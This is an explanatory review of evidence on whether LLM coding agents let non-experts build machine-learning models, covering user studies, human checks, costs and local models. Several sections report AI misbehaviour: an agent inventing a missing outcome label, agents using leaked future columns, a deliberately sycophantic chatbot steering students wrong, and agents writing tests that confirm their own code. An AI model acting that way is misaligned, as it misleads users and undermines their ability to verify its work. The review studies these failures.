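|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| DiLLS | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| MUSE | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |

An expert here is someone with more than five years of computer science training or experience of building agents, so a statistics student counted as a non-expert. Each interface had only three non-experts, so one more success or failure would noticeably change the results. Still, people from finance and architecture mostly failed with the raw log, which is roughly what a coding agent shows its user today. With a readable summary and a few warnings, they did nearly as well as the experts.

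All seven failures have a recorded time equal to the full 30-minute limit, which suggests that most of these people ran out of time rather than handing in a bad model. Five happened on the first task and two on the second. Failures were also more common with the stronger Claude model, but most participants used that model first. Half an hour of practice seems to have mattered more than which model they had. The clinic manager has no 30-minute limit, so the raw-log result may be too pessimistic for her.

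The same tasks also overstate the agents' ability because each came with a column to predict. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did not specify one in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. A large software company had used the task to hire data scientists, giving candidates several days and no AI. The participants had 30 minutes and GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

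Participants knew from the instructions that the data did not record who had left. They had to construct a substitute outcome and be clear about what a model built on it could show. The researchers had found that the agent, when given the whole task in a single prompt, made up the missing outcome from the same columns it then used to predict it. The same thing could happen if the clinic's data had no attendance column. The agent might label a patient "likely to miss" if he lives more than ten kilometres away and got no reminder, then train a model to predict this label from distance and reminders. The model would relearn the rule and score above 90% accuracy without learning anything about who turns up.

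Of the 20 participants, 15 handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models had this fault. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in an invalid result. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they finished less of the task. In the MUSE experiment, by contrast, the experts completed everything, presumably because working carefully and working quickly lead to the same result when the data include the outcome column.

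The researchers chose this task because it reliably produces the fault, so 11 in 15 is not an estimate of how often ordinary projects go wrong. They also describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. But in practice, many people who want a prediction have never recorded the thing they want to predict.

### What this says about reach and quality

The first test of democratisation was reach, meaning whether more people get a working model. Some doctors are already building tools by prompting a language model. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a proposal for judging such tools in healthcare, describes eye surgeons who used this method alone to develop a formula for planning laser surgery from the records of 1,268 eyes. Such cases show that it can be done, but journals publish the successes and nobody counts the failed attempts. The BCG trial does count people who gave up. In that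 trial, ChatGPT raised the share of consultants who handed in anything by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the task. Most consultants handed in something with or without ChatGPT, so it mainly changed how far they got.

In every study of users, the researchers supplied the problem and the data, and the participants had set time aside to take part. Whether language models open machine learning to non-experts also depends on whether someone like a busy clinic manager thinks of using a prediction at all, which the researchers did not test.

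The second test, quality, compares a non-expert's model with an expert's on new cases when both people start from the raw records. Each study covers only part of this comparison.

| Study | Who used the tool | Language model | What they started from | What the result was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Consultants, about 30% of whom had never coded | GPT-4 | Set tasks, with cleaning rules for the coding task | Data scientists' work |
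| Yao and colleagues | Mostly technical people | GPT-4 and smaller models | Selected images and sentences | The same people's work in a notebook |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | The researchers | GPT-4 | Prepared patient tables | A data scientist's models, on new patients |
| Ma and colleagues, students | Graduate students with mixed experience | Gemini, early 2025 | A table with planted errors | A marking scheme |
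| Chen and colleagues, MUSE | Nine non-experts and six experts | Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Kaggle tables | A check for mistakes |
| Ma and colleagues, professionals | Designers, managers, engineers and data scientists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A table without the outcome | A check for validity |

Wiles and colleagues studied both non-experts and experts but ran no test on new cases, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran such a test without non-experts. Together, the studies support at most the conclusion that a non-expert can probably get a model close in quality to a professional's when the table is ready and the question is fixed, since the language model does that part well by itself. Results get worse when the user has to do part of the framing, as happened to some extent with the football matches and much more clearly with the missing employee outcomes.

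All but two of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and their coding results are out of date. In 2024, a consultant had to guide GPT-4 through each step of a data-cleaning program. A current agent runs its own code, reads the errors and continues, and it would probably finish BCG's coding task from the written instructions. The 49-point gain therefore understates what a non-programmer could now achieve on such a task. Current models can probably also solve some of the problems that the consultants wrongly expected GPT-4 to solve.

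The results on framing may hold for longer, because better programming ability doesn't supply the clinic's definition of a missed visit. Sonnet 4.6 wrote fluent code and still invented an outcome. But newer models are better at some of this too. GPT-6 Astra stopped using the late hospital columns once it had information about when the prediction would be made. An agent that stopped to ask about the missing outcome would remove, for any user, the fault that Ma and colleagues saw in 11 of 15 models. No published experiment has yet tested agents that recent with untrained users.

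## Can a non-expert tell when the resulting model is wrong?

A bad model does little harm if its owner notices and throws it away. Studies suggest that people without training often fail to notice, even when someone has warned them to look for mistakes, although a few simple checks would expose many bad models. If N people each build one model, the number who end up using a bad one is

$$U = N \times p \times (1 - d)$$

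Here p is the share of models that are bad, and d is the share of bad models that their owners notice. One estimate of p comes from NextUnit-Bench, the benchmark of machine-maintenance tasks, where the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, delivered a program worse than two untuned models in 8.6% of runs. Nobody has measured d for models like these, so the table uses assumed values of 80% for a data scientist and 20% for a non-expert.

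| Agent | Bad models per 100 builders | Still in use among data scientists | Still in use among non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Gemma 4, on the user's own computer | 33 | 7 | 26 |

On these assumptions, a data scientist with the weak Gemma 4 is about as safe as a non-expert with the strongest agent. Non-experts therefore benefit more from improved reliability. Halving Astra's rate of bad models would spare the 100 non-experts three or four bad models, but the 100 data scientists only one. A run that crashes does not count toward U, because anyone can see that it failed.

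The 20% is loosely based on *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), a survey in which five of ten marketing and sales professionals noticed a fairly obvious flaw in an AI-written analysis, and only one noticed many of the others. The 80% is a guess. If non-experts noticed half of the bad models, Astra would leave them with four bad models instead of seven. The 9% is probably too low for someone like the clinic manager, because the benchmark's researchers had already defined the question and set aside the test cases, and they counted a program that exploited a flaw in the data as a good one.

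### A chatbot that agrees with its user

One reason to expect a low d is that a beginner's mistaken ideas can steer the tool. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates tried to repair two flawed models with the help of chatbots. Nearly all had taken or were taking an introductory machine learning course, and on average they answered three of five screening questions correctly. They knew more than the clinic manager but were not experts.

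One model predicted which people have a high income, and the other predicted wine quality. The researchers planted four errors in each, listed here roughly from most to least harmful.

| Income model (a random forest) | Wine model (logistic regression) |
|---|---|
| One class has ten times as many rows as the other | The columns have very different scales |
| Nothing limits the size of the trees, so they memorise the training rows | A setting holds the model back too strongly to fit the pattern |
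| The script splits the rows without shuffling them | The classes are slightly unbalanced, 55 to 45 |
| The script handles text categories wrongly | The training data contain extreme outliers |

The right fix depends on the data. Shuffling suits the income table, but with the clinic data it would put visits from the same patient in both the training and test sets. A beginner who learned to shuffle on the first project could easily do the same on the second.

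Each student used one chatbot for the income model and another for the wine model, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one answered, a separate language model that had the solutions inferred which of the student's beliefs were wrong and passed these to the chatbot. One chatbot was instructed to support the student's beliefs even when they were wrong. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the mistakes. The students didn't know about this difference.

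Bo and colleagues measured success on data that the students had not used, by F1, the combination of precision P and recall R:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A clinic model that flags 20 patients, including 6 of the 12 who will miss their visit, has a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.375. The researchers then expressed each student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

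$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{F1_{\text{student}} - F1_{\text{flawed}}}{F1_{\text{repaired}} - F1_{\text{flawed}}}$$

If the flawed model scores 0.40 and the fully repaired one 0.60, a student who reaches 0.50 has a relative gain of 50%. The average gain was 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one, and the 4.8% gain was not statistically different from zero. The standard deviation for the agreeing chatbot was 63 points, so some students must have made their model worse.

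The students brought a similar number of mistaken ideas to each chatbot and relied on both to a similar degree. But they acted on wrong or irrelevant advice (over-reliance) in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one. One student asked the agreeing chatbot a misguided question, received code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several rounds trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

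When asked to compare the two chatbots, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the difference in agreeableness. Twelve saw no difference at all, and five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting. They rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although they felt that the one that corrected them had offered more alternative ideas and improved their model more. Some blamed themselves for poor prompts. Another student ignored a correct warning about overfitting and then rated the chatbot that gave the warning as unreliable.

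Bo and colleagues made the chatbot agreeable on purpose, so the study measures how agreeableness affects beginners, not how often ordinary chatbots are agreeable. The gap is probably also wider than in normal use. The correcting chatbot had help from a model that had the answers, and the researchers encouraged students to put their own theories first in their questions, which gave the agreeing chatbot more to agree with. Students who often used chatbots were also less affected. Still, the clinic manager might well tell an agent, correctly, that follow-up calls are closely linked to missed visits, and nothing would prompt an agreeable agent to ask when staff make the calls.

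### Checking an analysis by reading it

The obvious way to check an agent's work is to read what it did. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 22 people who analyse data at a large software company. They received AI-written answers to questions such as which flights are cheapest, along with the code, an explanation and the tables from each step. Most of the answers contained an error. The analysts usually began by trying to work out what the AI had done. Once something looked wrong, they mostly turned to the data to see whether the result made sense.

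In a study by Gu and colleagues, analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 of 52 reviews of AI-generated data analyses. Some of the best catches took only general knowledge. One analyst objected to a list of Indian films because "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie", and another thought 2,800 flights in a day was too many. People who didn't know Python could often follow the steps if they knew another data language, such as SQL. But the AI's plausible explanation misled one analyst, who used it to work out what the answer should look like, found that the answer matched, and approved a wrong result. The tasks involved filtering and counting. The study did not test machine learning pipelines, where the result is a score that can't easily be checked with general knowledge.

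Virk and Liu's professionals are closer to the clinic manager, since none had worked in programming or data science. The ten of them reviewed eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales, described in plain language. A note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three who found the most flaws earned a bonus. No flaw was noticed by everyone, and they missed some serious ones entirely. In the obvious case, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half of them noticed. When the researchers broke the explanation into clear steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed. When they also listed alternative methods for every step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the technical detail was distracting. These groups are tiny, and the analyses came from a weaker model than today's models, which would presumably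 make fewer such mistakes.

Better displays don't reliably solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), people supervised an agent that looks things up on the web. When the question was how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer despite human review. Twelve people then tried a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the MUSE experiment, readable summaries did help non-experts, but those interfaces also pointed to particular suspicious steps.

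Asking the agent to check its own work helps only partly. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their finished work more than 99% of the time, and when a check reported an error, it was correct 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they correctly found. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. An agent that treats the follow-up column as legitimate would write a test to confirm that its program reads the column correctly.

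### Five checks that need little expertise

Checking what a model does is easier than checking how the agent built it. The five checks below need a spreadsheet, some time and, in one case, a second tool.

Before the agent sees anything, the manager moves the latest 1,000 appointments into a separate test file that the agent cannot open. When the program is finished, she runs it on those rows with the attendance column removed and counts the correct and incorrect predictions herself. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* argues that protection against leakage should be built into the system rather than left to the practitioner's discretion. Keeping the test file from the agent is a simple version of that protection.

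The sealed file exposes a score that is too high because the agent picked the one program out of many that scored best by luck, made a bug in its scoring code or split the rows at random. Holding out the latest appointments suits the clinic. Where dates don't matter, as with a collection of medical photographs, all of one person's records should stay on the same side of the split. Engineers who build vision systems for cars similarly separate their data by time, place or driving sequence, according to *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026).

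The sealed file does not reveal the problem with the follow-up column, because staff have already filled in that column there too. The file also works only once, because if the manager reports the result to the agent and asks for a better model, it becomes another validation set.

The manager can compare the model with a simple rule, such as phoning everyone who missed their previous visit. Suppose this rule picks out 150 of the 1,000 sealed appointments, and 40 of those patients failed to come. She then counts the missed visits among the 150 appointments the model rated riskiest. If she finds 60, the model is useful. If she finds 42, the rule does nearly as well and needs no maintenance.

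With enough test cases, a comparison with two untuned models would by definition expose all nine of Astra's bad models in the calculation above. This check could therefore help a non-expert more than a better agent would. It doesn't catch leaks, because a model that uses the follow-up column easily beats any rule that doesn't use leaked data. A huge margin over the rule is a reason to suspect a leak, but the manager has to know that.

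**A repeated run.** She gives the agent the same request three times in fresh sessions. Chen, Zeng and Barros report that two runs of the same agent on a single NextUnit-Bench dataset could differ by more than 30 points out of 100, so one run may be unusually poor. Repeating the request can also reveal hidden decisions. If one run finds 600 missed visits in the spreadsheet and another finds 680, they have probably treated late cancellations differently, and the manager can say which is right. But agreement between runs proves little. In the hospital experiment, Astra used a column of data from the future in all ten runs until it had information about the timing.

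The manager can run AutoGluon on the same rows as a control. It usually scores close to a good agent on a clean table, so a large gap in either direction needs explaining. If AutoGluon is far ahead on the sealed rows, the agent has probably made a mistake. If the agent is far ahead, it may have built a useful column or exploited a leak. This doesn't apply to raw sensor recordings, where agents usually score higher anyway. The control also won't expose the follow-up column, because AutoGluon would use it too.

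The clinic can test the model on new cases by saving a month of predictions, each made two days before the visit, and checking them against attendance. With 400 appointments, about 48 patients will miss theirs. A model that relies on the follow-up column was expected to catch about 34 of them but will flag hardly anyone. The same kind of trial would expose the shortcut in the air-handling unit data, where the agents had learned a shared schedule of faults.

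A month is too short to detect small differences. With 48 missed visits, a recall of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The receptionist also shouldn't act on the predictions during the trial, because a patient who comes after a phone call would be counted as a false alarm.

Feedback of this kind may also teach people how far to trust an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Among those who never learned the answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the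 one that was always right. The study used puzzles rather than real predictions, for which feedback can take anywhere from days in a clinic to years at a bank that lends money. Without feedback, people's confidence is a poor guide. The BCG consultants, for example, overestimated what GPT-4 could solve.

The table shows which faults in a clinic model each check would expose. The simple rule and the AutoML control both use the sealed rows.

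| Fault | Sealed test | Simple rule | Repeated run | AutoML control | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up column | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| High score from a random split | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bug in the agent's scoring code | Yes | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Model that flags nobody | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unusually weak run | No | If very weak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late cancellations treated as attended | No | No | Sometimes | No | If she counts empty slots |

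A manager with time for only two checks should score the simple rule on sealed rows and run the trial. None of the user studies, from BCG's to MUSE, gave participants a list of checks like this, so it is not known how well non-experts would carry them out.

### What the manager knows and a data scientist doesn't

Non-experts may well be better placed to judge a model than the calculation at the start suggests. A data scientist from outside would have to ask when staff fill in the follow-up column, but the manager already knows. If that kind of knowledge exposes the worst errors, d could be higher for her than for the expert.

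Some evidence supports this. The analysts in Gu and colleagues' study caught errors because a film or a number of flights looked wrong. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners who don't yet have the true outcomes fall back on domain knowledge. Some write rules, such as that a customer's age must be between 0 and 120, and some check whether predictions match the known rate in the population. The manager could do the same. If 12% of patients usually miss their visits and the model predicts 30% for next week, something is wrong.

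Virk and Liu's results are evidence against it. The professionals they studied worked in marketing and sales, yet most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. All ten overlooked that a plan to maximise sales left out the option of spending more than the company had spent before. They had the knowledge to object but did not apply it to a technical description. They were also better at spotting visible mistakes than omissions, and the problem with the follow-up column is a missing fact about timing.

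General knowledge of a field may not be enough either. In the air-handling data, the faults followed a schedule, so the hour of the day and the day of the week helped predict them. Chen, Zeng and Barros found that agents which had never seen the data sometimes planned to use these columns, as building engineers routinely do. Their programs scored up to 37, compared with at most 16 for plans without the columns. An engineer who didn't know how the researchers had introduced the faults would probably have approved the list of columns. The clinic manager knows how the data in her own spreadsheet was produced, but she wouldn't know this about a dataset she had downloaded.

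The difference between the two studies suggests how the manager could use her knowledge. Gu and colleagues' analysts reacted to concrete results, and several of Virk and Liu's professionals asked for graphs and examples instead of descriptions of methods. The manager may therefore learn more from the names of the twenty patients the model ranks as most likely to miss their visit than from a page on cross-validation. She could also try to fill in every column the model uses for an appointment next week, and would find that she had nothing to enter yet for the follow-up call.

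A visual tool can serve the same purpose. *CUVE* (Kuppusami, Wang and Nacenta, 2026) presents a program for building classifiers without code, in which the user designs a small picture for each row of the table. A circle's size might show the days between booking and visit, and a red square might mark a follow-up call. An image classifier trains on these pictures, and the user can then group them by whether the prediction was right and look for patterns. At the clinic, red squares would appear on 420 of the 600 missed visits and on none of the visits that patients kept. The manager would easily see this pattern, but she would still have to ask why it was so perfect.

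The evidence for CUVE is preliminary. Sixteen people, half with no practical experience of machine learning, built a model both with CUVE and with prepared Python code. All said the pictures helped them understand the data or find patterns. The non-experts rated CUVE 16.3 points higher than Python on a standard 100-point usability scale, yet six of the eight said they preferred Python, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Several participants thought users would still need some prior knowledge. Kuppusami and colleagues did not measure how good the models were or whether anyone caught an error, so the pictures may make people feel they understand a model without helping them see when it is wrong.

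## What does it cost to build models this way, and who can afford it?

For a spreadsheet like the clinic's, an agent's attempt to build a model can cost less than a dollar. Models that learn from images or audio cost more, mostly because of the hardware, and costs are highest for people who must keep their data on site.

AutoML is cheaper than a language-model agent. AutoGluon and FLAML are free, and an ordinary computer can handle 5,000 rows, so the clinic manager would spend only her time. With an agent, the company that runs the language model usually charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. If the agent trains neural networks, there is also the cost of a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once, which the agent often needs for hours.

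### What one model costs

The most detailed spending figures come from *ScienceFlow* (2026), in which a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab ran an agent three times on each of the 75 past Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap language model, and won medals in 70.2% of attempts. Its model calls cost between $0.006 and $4.45 per competition, with a median of $0.35.

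These figures are too low for a real user like the clinic manager, who would pay for the whole run, because the team stopped counting at the first program that earned a medal. The costs for the 21 competitions in which no run won a medal are a better guide because they cover the full run. They range from $0.20 to $4.10 and average $1.91. Seven of the 21 have exactly the same cost, $4.1043, which suggests that the team filled in an estimate.

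The five easier competitions on tables are closest to the clinic's case. The agent needed no GPU for any of them, and its model calls cost between 1 and 53 cents. The choice of language model can affect the cost far more than the task does. On one of these tables, the Huawei team compared four models over 24 hours. GLM-5.1 reached a ROC AUC of 0.995 for $5.81, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.988 for about 10 cents. The team's main results list 53 cents for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on that competition, so costs can also vary several-fold between set-ups.

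For GPUs, Hugging Face, a website where people share and run AI models, lists rental from $0.60 an hour. The cost of a project is then roughly

$$C = n\,(L + g\,h\,p)$$

Here n is the number of runs, L is the cost of the model calls in one run, g is the number of GPUs, h is the number of hours each GPU is rented, and p is the hourly price. The table uses the figures above and an assumed 24 hours of rental for the image models.

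| Job | Model calls | GPU rental | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, cheap language model | $0.53 | None | $0.53 | $1.59 |
| Spreadsheet, GLM-5.1 | $5.81 | None | $5.81 | $17.43 |
| Images, cheap language model, one GPU | $1.91 | $14.40 | $16.31 | $48.93 |
| Images, cheap language model, two GPUs | $1.91 | $28.80 | $30.71 | $92.13 |

The image jobs would probably cost more, because $0.60 is the lowest price and is unlikely to cover the kind of GPU that researchers use. The Huawei agent also had 16 to 32 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, much more than an office laptop, though processing the clinic's small table wouldn't require that much.

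Hugging Face has its own agent, ML Intern, which works from a chat message. *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) describes how a staff member used it to replace a program that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The original program was a language model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and needed about 20 GB of memory. The agent used the original model to label 8,797 example requests, trained a model less than a tenth of its size on the answers, and delivered the new model the next day. The new model runs without a GPU, and the computing for the whole project cost $16. The same person made five more models this way over the following days.

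ML Intern asks for a budget before it spends anything and runs a small test before the main job, which would protect a beginner from an unexpected bill. But the staff member in this case was not a beginner. They knew which model to imitate and how much memory it took, and had already found that the only smaller versions available were compressed copies. The post's main quality figure, 99.7% valid output, is also little evidence of whether the rewritten prompts are good. The case is a good example of how cheaply an informed person can now get a custom model, but weak evidence about anyone else.

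### Where the computing time goes

In the 54 competitions for which the Huawei team had detailed records, the processors ran at 27.5% of capacity on average. At that rate, about $10 of the $14.40 cost of renting a GPU for a day would pay for unused capacity.

The team therefore gave its agent a controller that watches running jobs and stops those that seem unlikely to be useful. Without it, the medal rate on the 22 easier competitions fell from 80.3% to 69.7%. Stopping early also saves money. The agent won medals in 54 competitions, 35 of them within four hours, a sixth of the time allowed.

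Agents also waste compute by repeating the same mistake. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied AIDE and a similar system, ML-Master, on nine competitions with tabular data. Each run had two hours on 22 processor cores, with GPT-5-mini as the language model. In AIDE's search tree, the language model sees a crash's error message only when it writes the program to repair that crash, so it repeats the mistake on other branches. For example, it kept giving LightGBM, a package for decision-tree models, an option that the installed version no longer accepted.

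The remedy was a shared list of errors and fixes. When a program crashes, the system records the type of error and its cause, and when another program succeeds, it records the fix. Every new program starts with this list. Repeated bugs fell from 46% to 7.8% of the errors AIDE ran into, and gold medals rose from 22 to 38 in 90 runs. Seventeen of AIDE's original runs had produced nothing usable, and with the list none failed. The models themselves improved less, and on seven of the nine competitions the average score of the successful runs changed by less than 0.02.

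The same interpretation fits another of the study's remedies, instructions to spend leftover time tuning hyperparameters. Au and colleagues report that these instructions raised AIDE's scores on seven of nine competitions, by as much as 0.388. On that competition, four of AIDE's ten ordinary runs had failed and the other six averaged 0.969. Counting the failures as zero gives an average of 0.581, which is 0.388 lower. The 0.218 gain on another competition likewise matches the effect of counting three failed runs as zero. The instructions seem to have prevented failed runs in these two competitions, and the figures provide little evidence about whether tuning itself helped.

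Au and colleagues also changed how the agent recovers from repeated errors. When the same error keeps returning, the agent goes back to the point where it first appeared and chooses among the alternatives there by Thompson sampling. It draws one number from each alternative's probability distribution of likely quality and follows the alternative with the highest number. An untried alternative has an expected quality of 0.5. Three crashes lower this to 0.2, so the agent rarely returns to that alternative but does not rule it out.

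Data analysis was another source of waste. When the researchers planted misleading findings about the data in the agents' prompts, the agents tended to ignore them. That protects a user from bad findings, but it also suggests that some analyses add to the cost without influencing what the agents build. An agent could plot the clinic's follow-up column against attendance, print a near-perfect pattern, and not act on it.

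More efficient software could make each experiment cheaper. Phani, Strauss and Schelter (2026) point out in *stratum* that the standard Python packages were designed for someone working through one analysis at a time, while an agent may run thousands of overlapping programs. Their system combines a batch of programs into one plan and runs it on faster software. If ten programs all begin by loading the clinic's spreadsheet and counting the days between booking and visit, the computer can do that work once.

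In early experiments, stratum ran programs up to 16.6 times faster, but that figure excludes the time the language model takes to write them. If writing and running each take half of a session, the maximum speed-up shortens the session by about 47%. The clinic's models train in minutes, so the manager would hardly notice the difference, but a company running thousands of pipelines would.

### Reusing what earlier runs learned

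Another way to cut costs is to reuse lessons from earlier tasks. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) presents HASTE, an agent that writes down lessons after every competition. Some apply to all of machine learning, such as a warning that adding a weak model to an ensemble can make a strong one worse. Others apply to one kind of data, such as tables or images, and most apply to a single competition. Before each new task, HASTE loads only the lessons that apply to it.

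HASTE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 12 hours per competition, raised its medal rate on the 22 easier MLE-bench competitions from 40.9% to 77.3% as it accumulated lessons. Runs that reused lessons also reached their best score after an average of 7.8 rounds of improvement, down from 16.3, which would roughly halve the cost of that stage.

The increase in medals overstates what a new user would gain. Kim and colleagues reran only the 13 competitions in which HASTE had failed. It won medals in 8 of them, but a second attempt can succeed by luck. In a smaller experiment, HASTE ran eight competitions with no lessons loaded. It won gold in an eye disease detection contest that it had failed on its first attempt, but no medal in the free-pizza contest, where it had first won silver.

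The lessons also came from the same 22 competitions. In the reruns, HASTE did not load notes about the specific competition, but it could load general lessons drawn from such notes, possibly including some from its own failed attempt at that competition. Even on its first attempts, HASTE already had between 5 and 59 lessons. Kim and colleagues ran each competition only once per condition and list a test on unseen tasks as future work.

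The eight-competition experiment showed that more lessons are not always better. With the relevant lessons, HASTE won a medal in all eight competitions. With all 159 lessons, it won medals in five, the same as with no lessons, and wrote twice as many tokens. However, the relevant lessons included notes from earlier attempts at the same competition. A company that rebuilds the same model every year would have such notes, but a clinic building its first model would not. The clinic would have only the general lessons and those about tables, and HASTE won medals in just two of five competitions on tables.

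In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, lessons from other competitions improved an agent's results on held-out ones, which is better evidence that reuse helps on new tasks. So reuse probably helps, but mostly those who can draw on someone else's past runs. A software firm that builds attendance models for a hundred clinics could collect such lessons and share them easily, since HASTE stores them as plain text. The firm would also need to check them, because HASTE judges a change by the validation score. If using a follow-up column raised one clinic's score, the firm might pass on the advice to use that column to the other clinics.

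### Models that run on site

A clinic that can't send patient records to an outside company can't use a cheap hosted model in the usual way, and the small local agents in NextUnit-Bench did no better than AutoML.

Training a small model for this work helps a great deal. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.6, an open model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. They first trained it on records of successful modelling sessions. Then they let it run its own experiments and rewarded the decisions that led to each result. A crash earned −1, a bronze- or silver-medal score earned 1, and a gold-medal score earned 2, plus or minus a small amount if the result improved or worsened. The training tasks did not include any MLE-bench competitions.

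On the 22 easier competitions, training raised the small model's medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%. That matches the much larger GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 in the same software, and is slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.3%. The trained model also won medals in 69.7% of competitions when it ran in Claude Code, so its skill does not depend on one scaffold. But its developers rewarded it for winning Kaggle medals and mainly tested it on them too. The results show that a small model can learn to build models from prepared data, but not whether it would do as well with a messy clinic spreadsheet.

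Even with a smaller language model, building models this way takes powerful hardware. For each competition, MLExpert had an NVIDIA H200 (a GPU made for data centres), 220 GB of memory and up to 12 hours. Training on the clinic's table wouldn't need that GPU, but the language model needs hardware to run on. Although it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, all 35 billion have to be in memory. At the same size per parameter as the 9-billion-parameter model that ML Intern replaced, they would take up about 78 GB. Compressed versions need less, but an office computer would still struggle.

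*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) is aimed at small engineering teams with private data or few GPUs. Its agent runs on Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters that an organisation can install on its own machines. Gemma lacked built-in support for the structured replies the software requires, so Stocker had to write code to repair them. The agent completed both Kaggle tasks it was given. But Stocker ran Gemma through Google's cloud service, so the study does not test the local installation Stocker argues for.

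A cheaper compromise would be for the clinic to withhold its records and column names from a hosted language model, as LACE did, and run the resulting programs on site. But the clinic would give up the main advantage of a language model, because an agent without access to the column names can't ask about one called "follow-up call".

### Who gains access and who does not

People who have a table of data, permission to share it and an internet connection gain the most. Three attempts with a cheap model cost them less than a few minutes of a data scientist's time, so money is no longer much of an obstacle. They save the most if they would otherwise have hired someone to clean the data and create new columns.

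People who need a model for images or sound can also get one for tens of dollars, if they know they need a GPU and can judge how long to rent it. An agent that asks for a budget first makes this somewhat easier. Each failed run adds to the cost, and beginners are likely to need more runs. The cost also depends on the language model. Au and colleagues' study included just over a thousand two-hour runs, and they estimate that repeating it with a frontier model, at about ten times the price per token, would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That is at least ten dollars a run, even without a GPU.

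If an organisation's data cannot leave the site, its options depend on its size. A hospital group with its own servers can install a model like Gemma and have engineers maintain it. A small clinic under the same privacy rules can't easily do either. It may do best with AutoGluon on the office computer, which is free and keeps the data on site, but the manager still has to make the same decisions as before.
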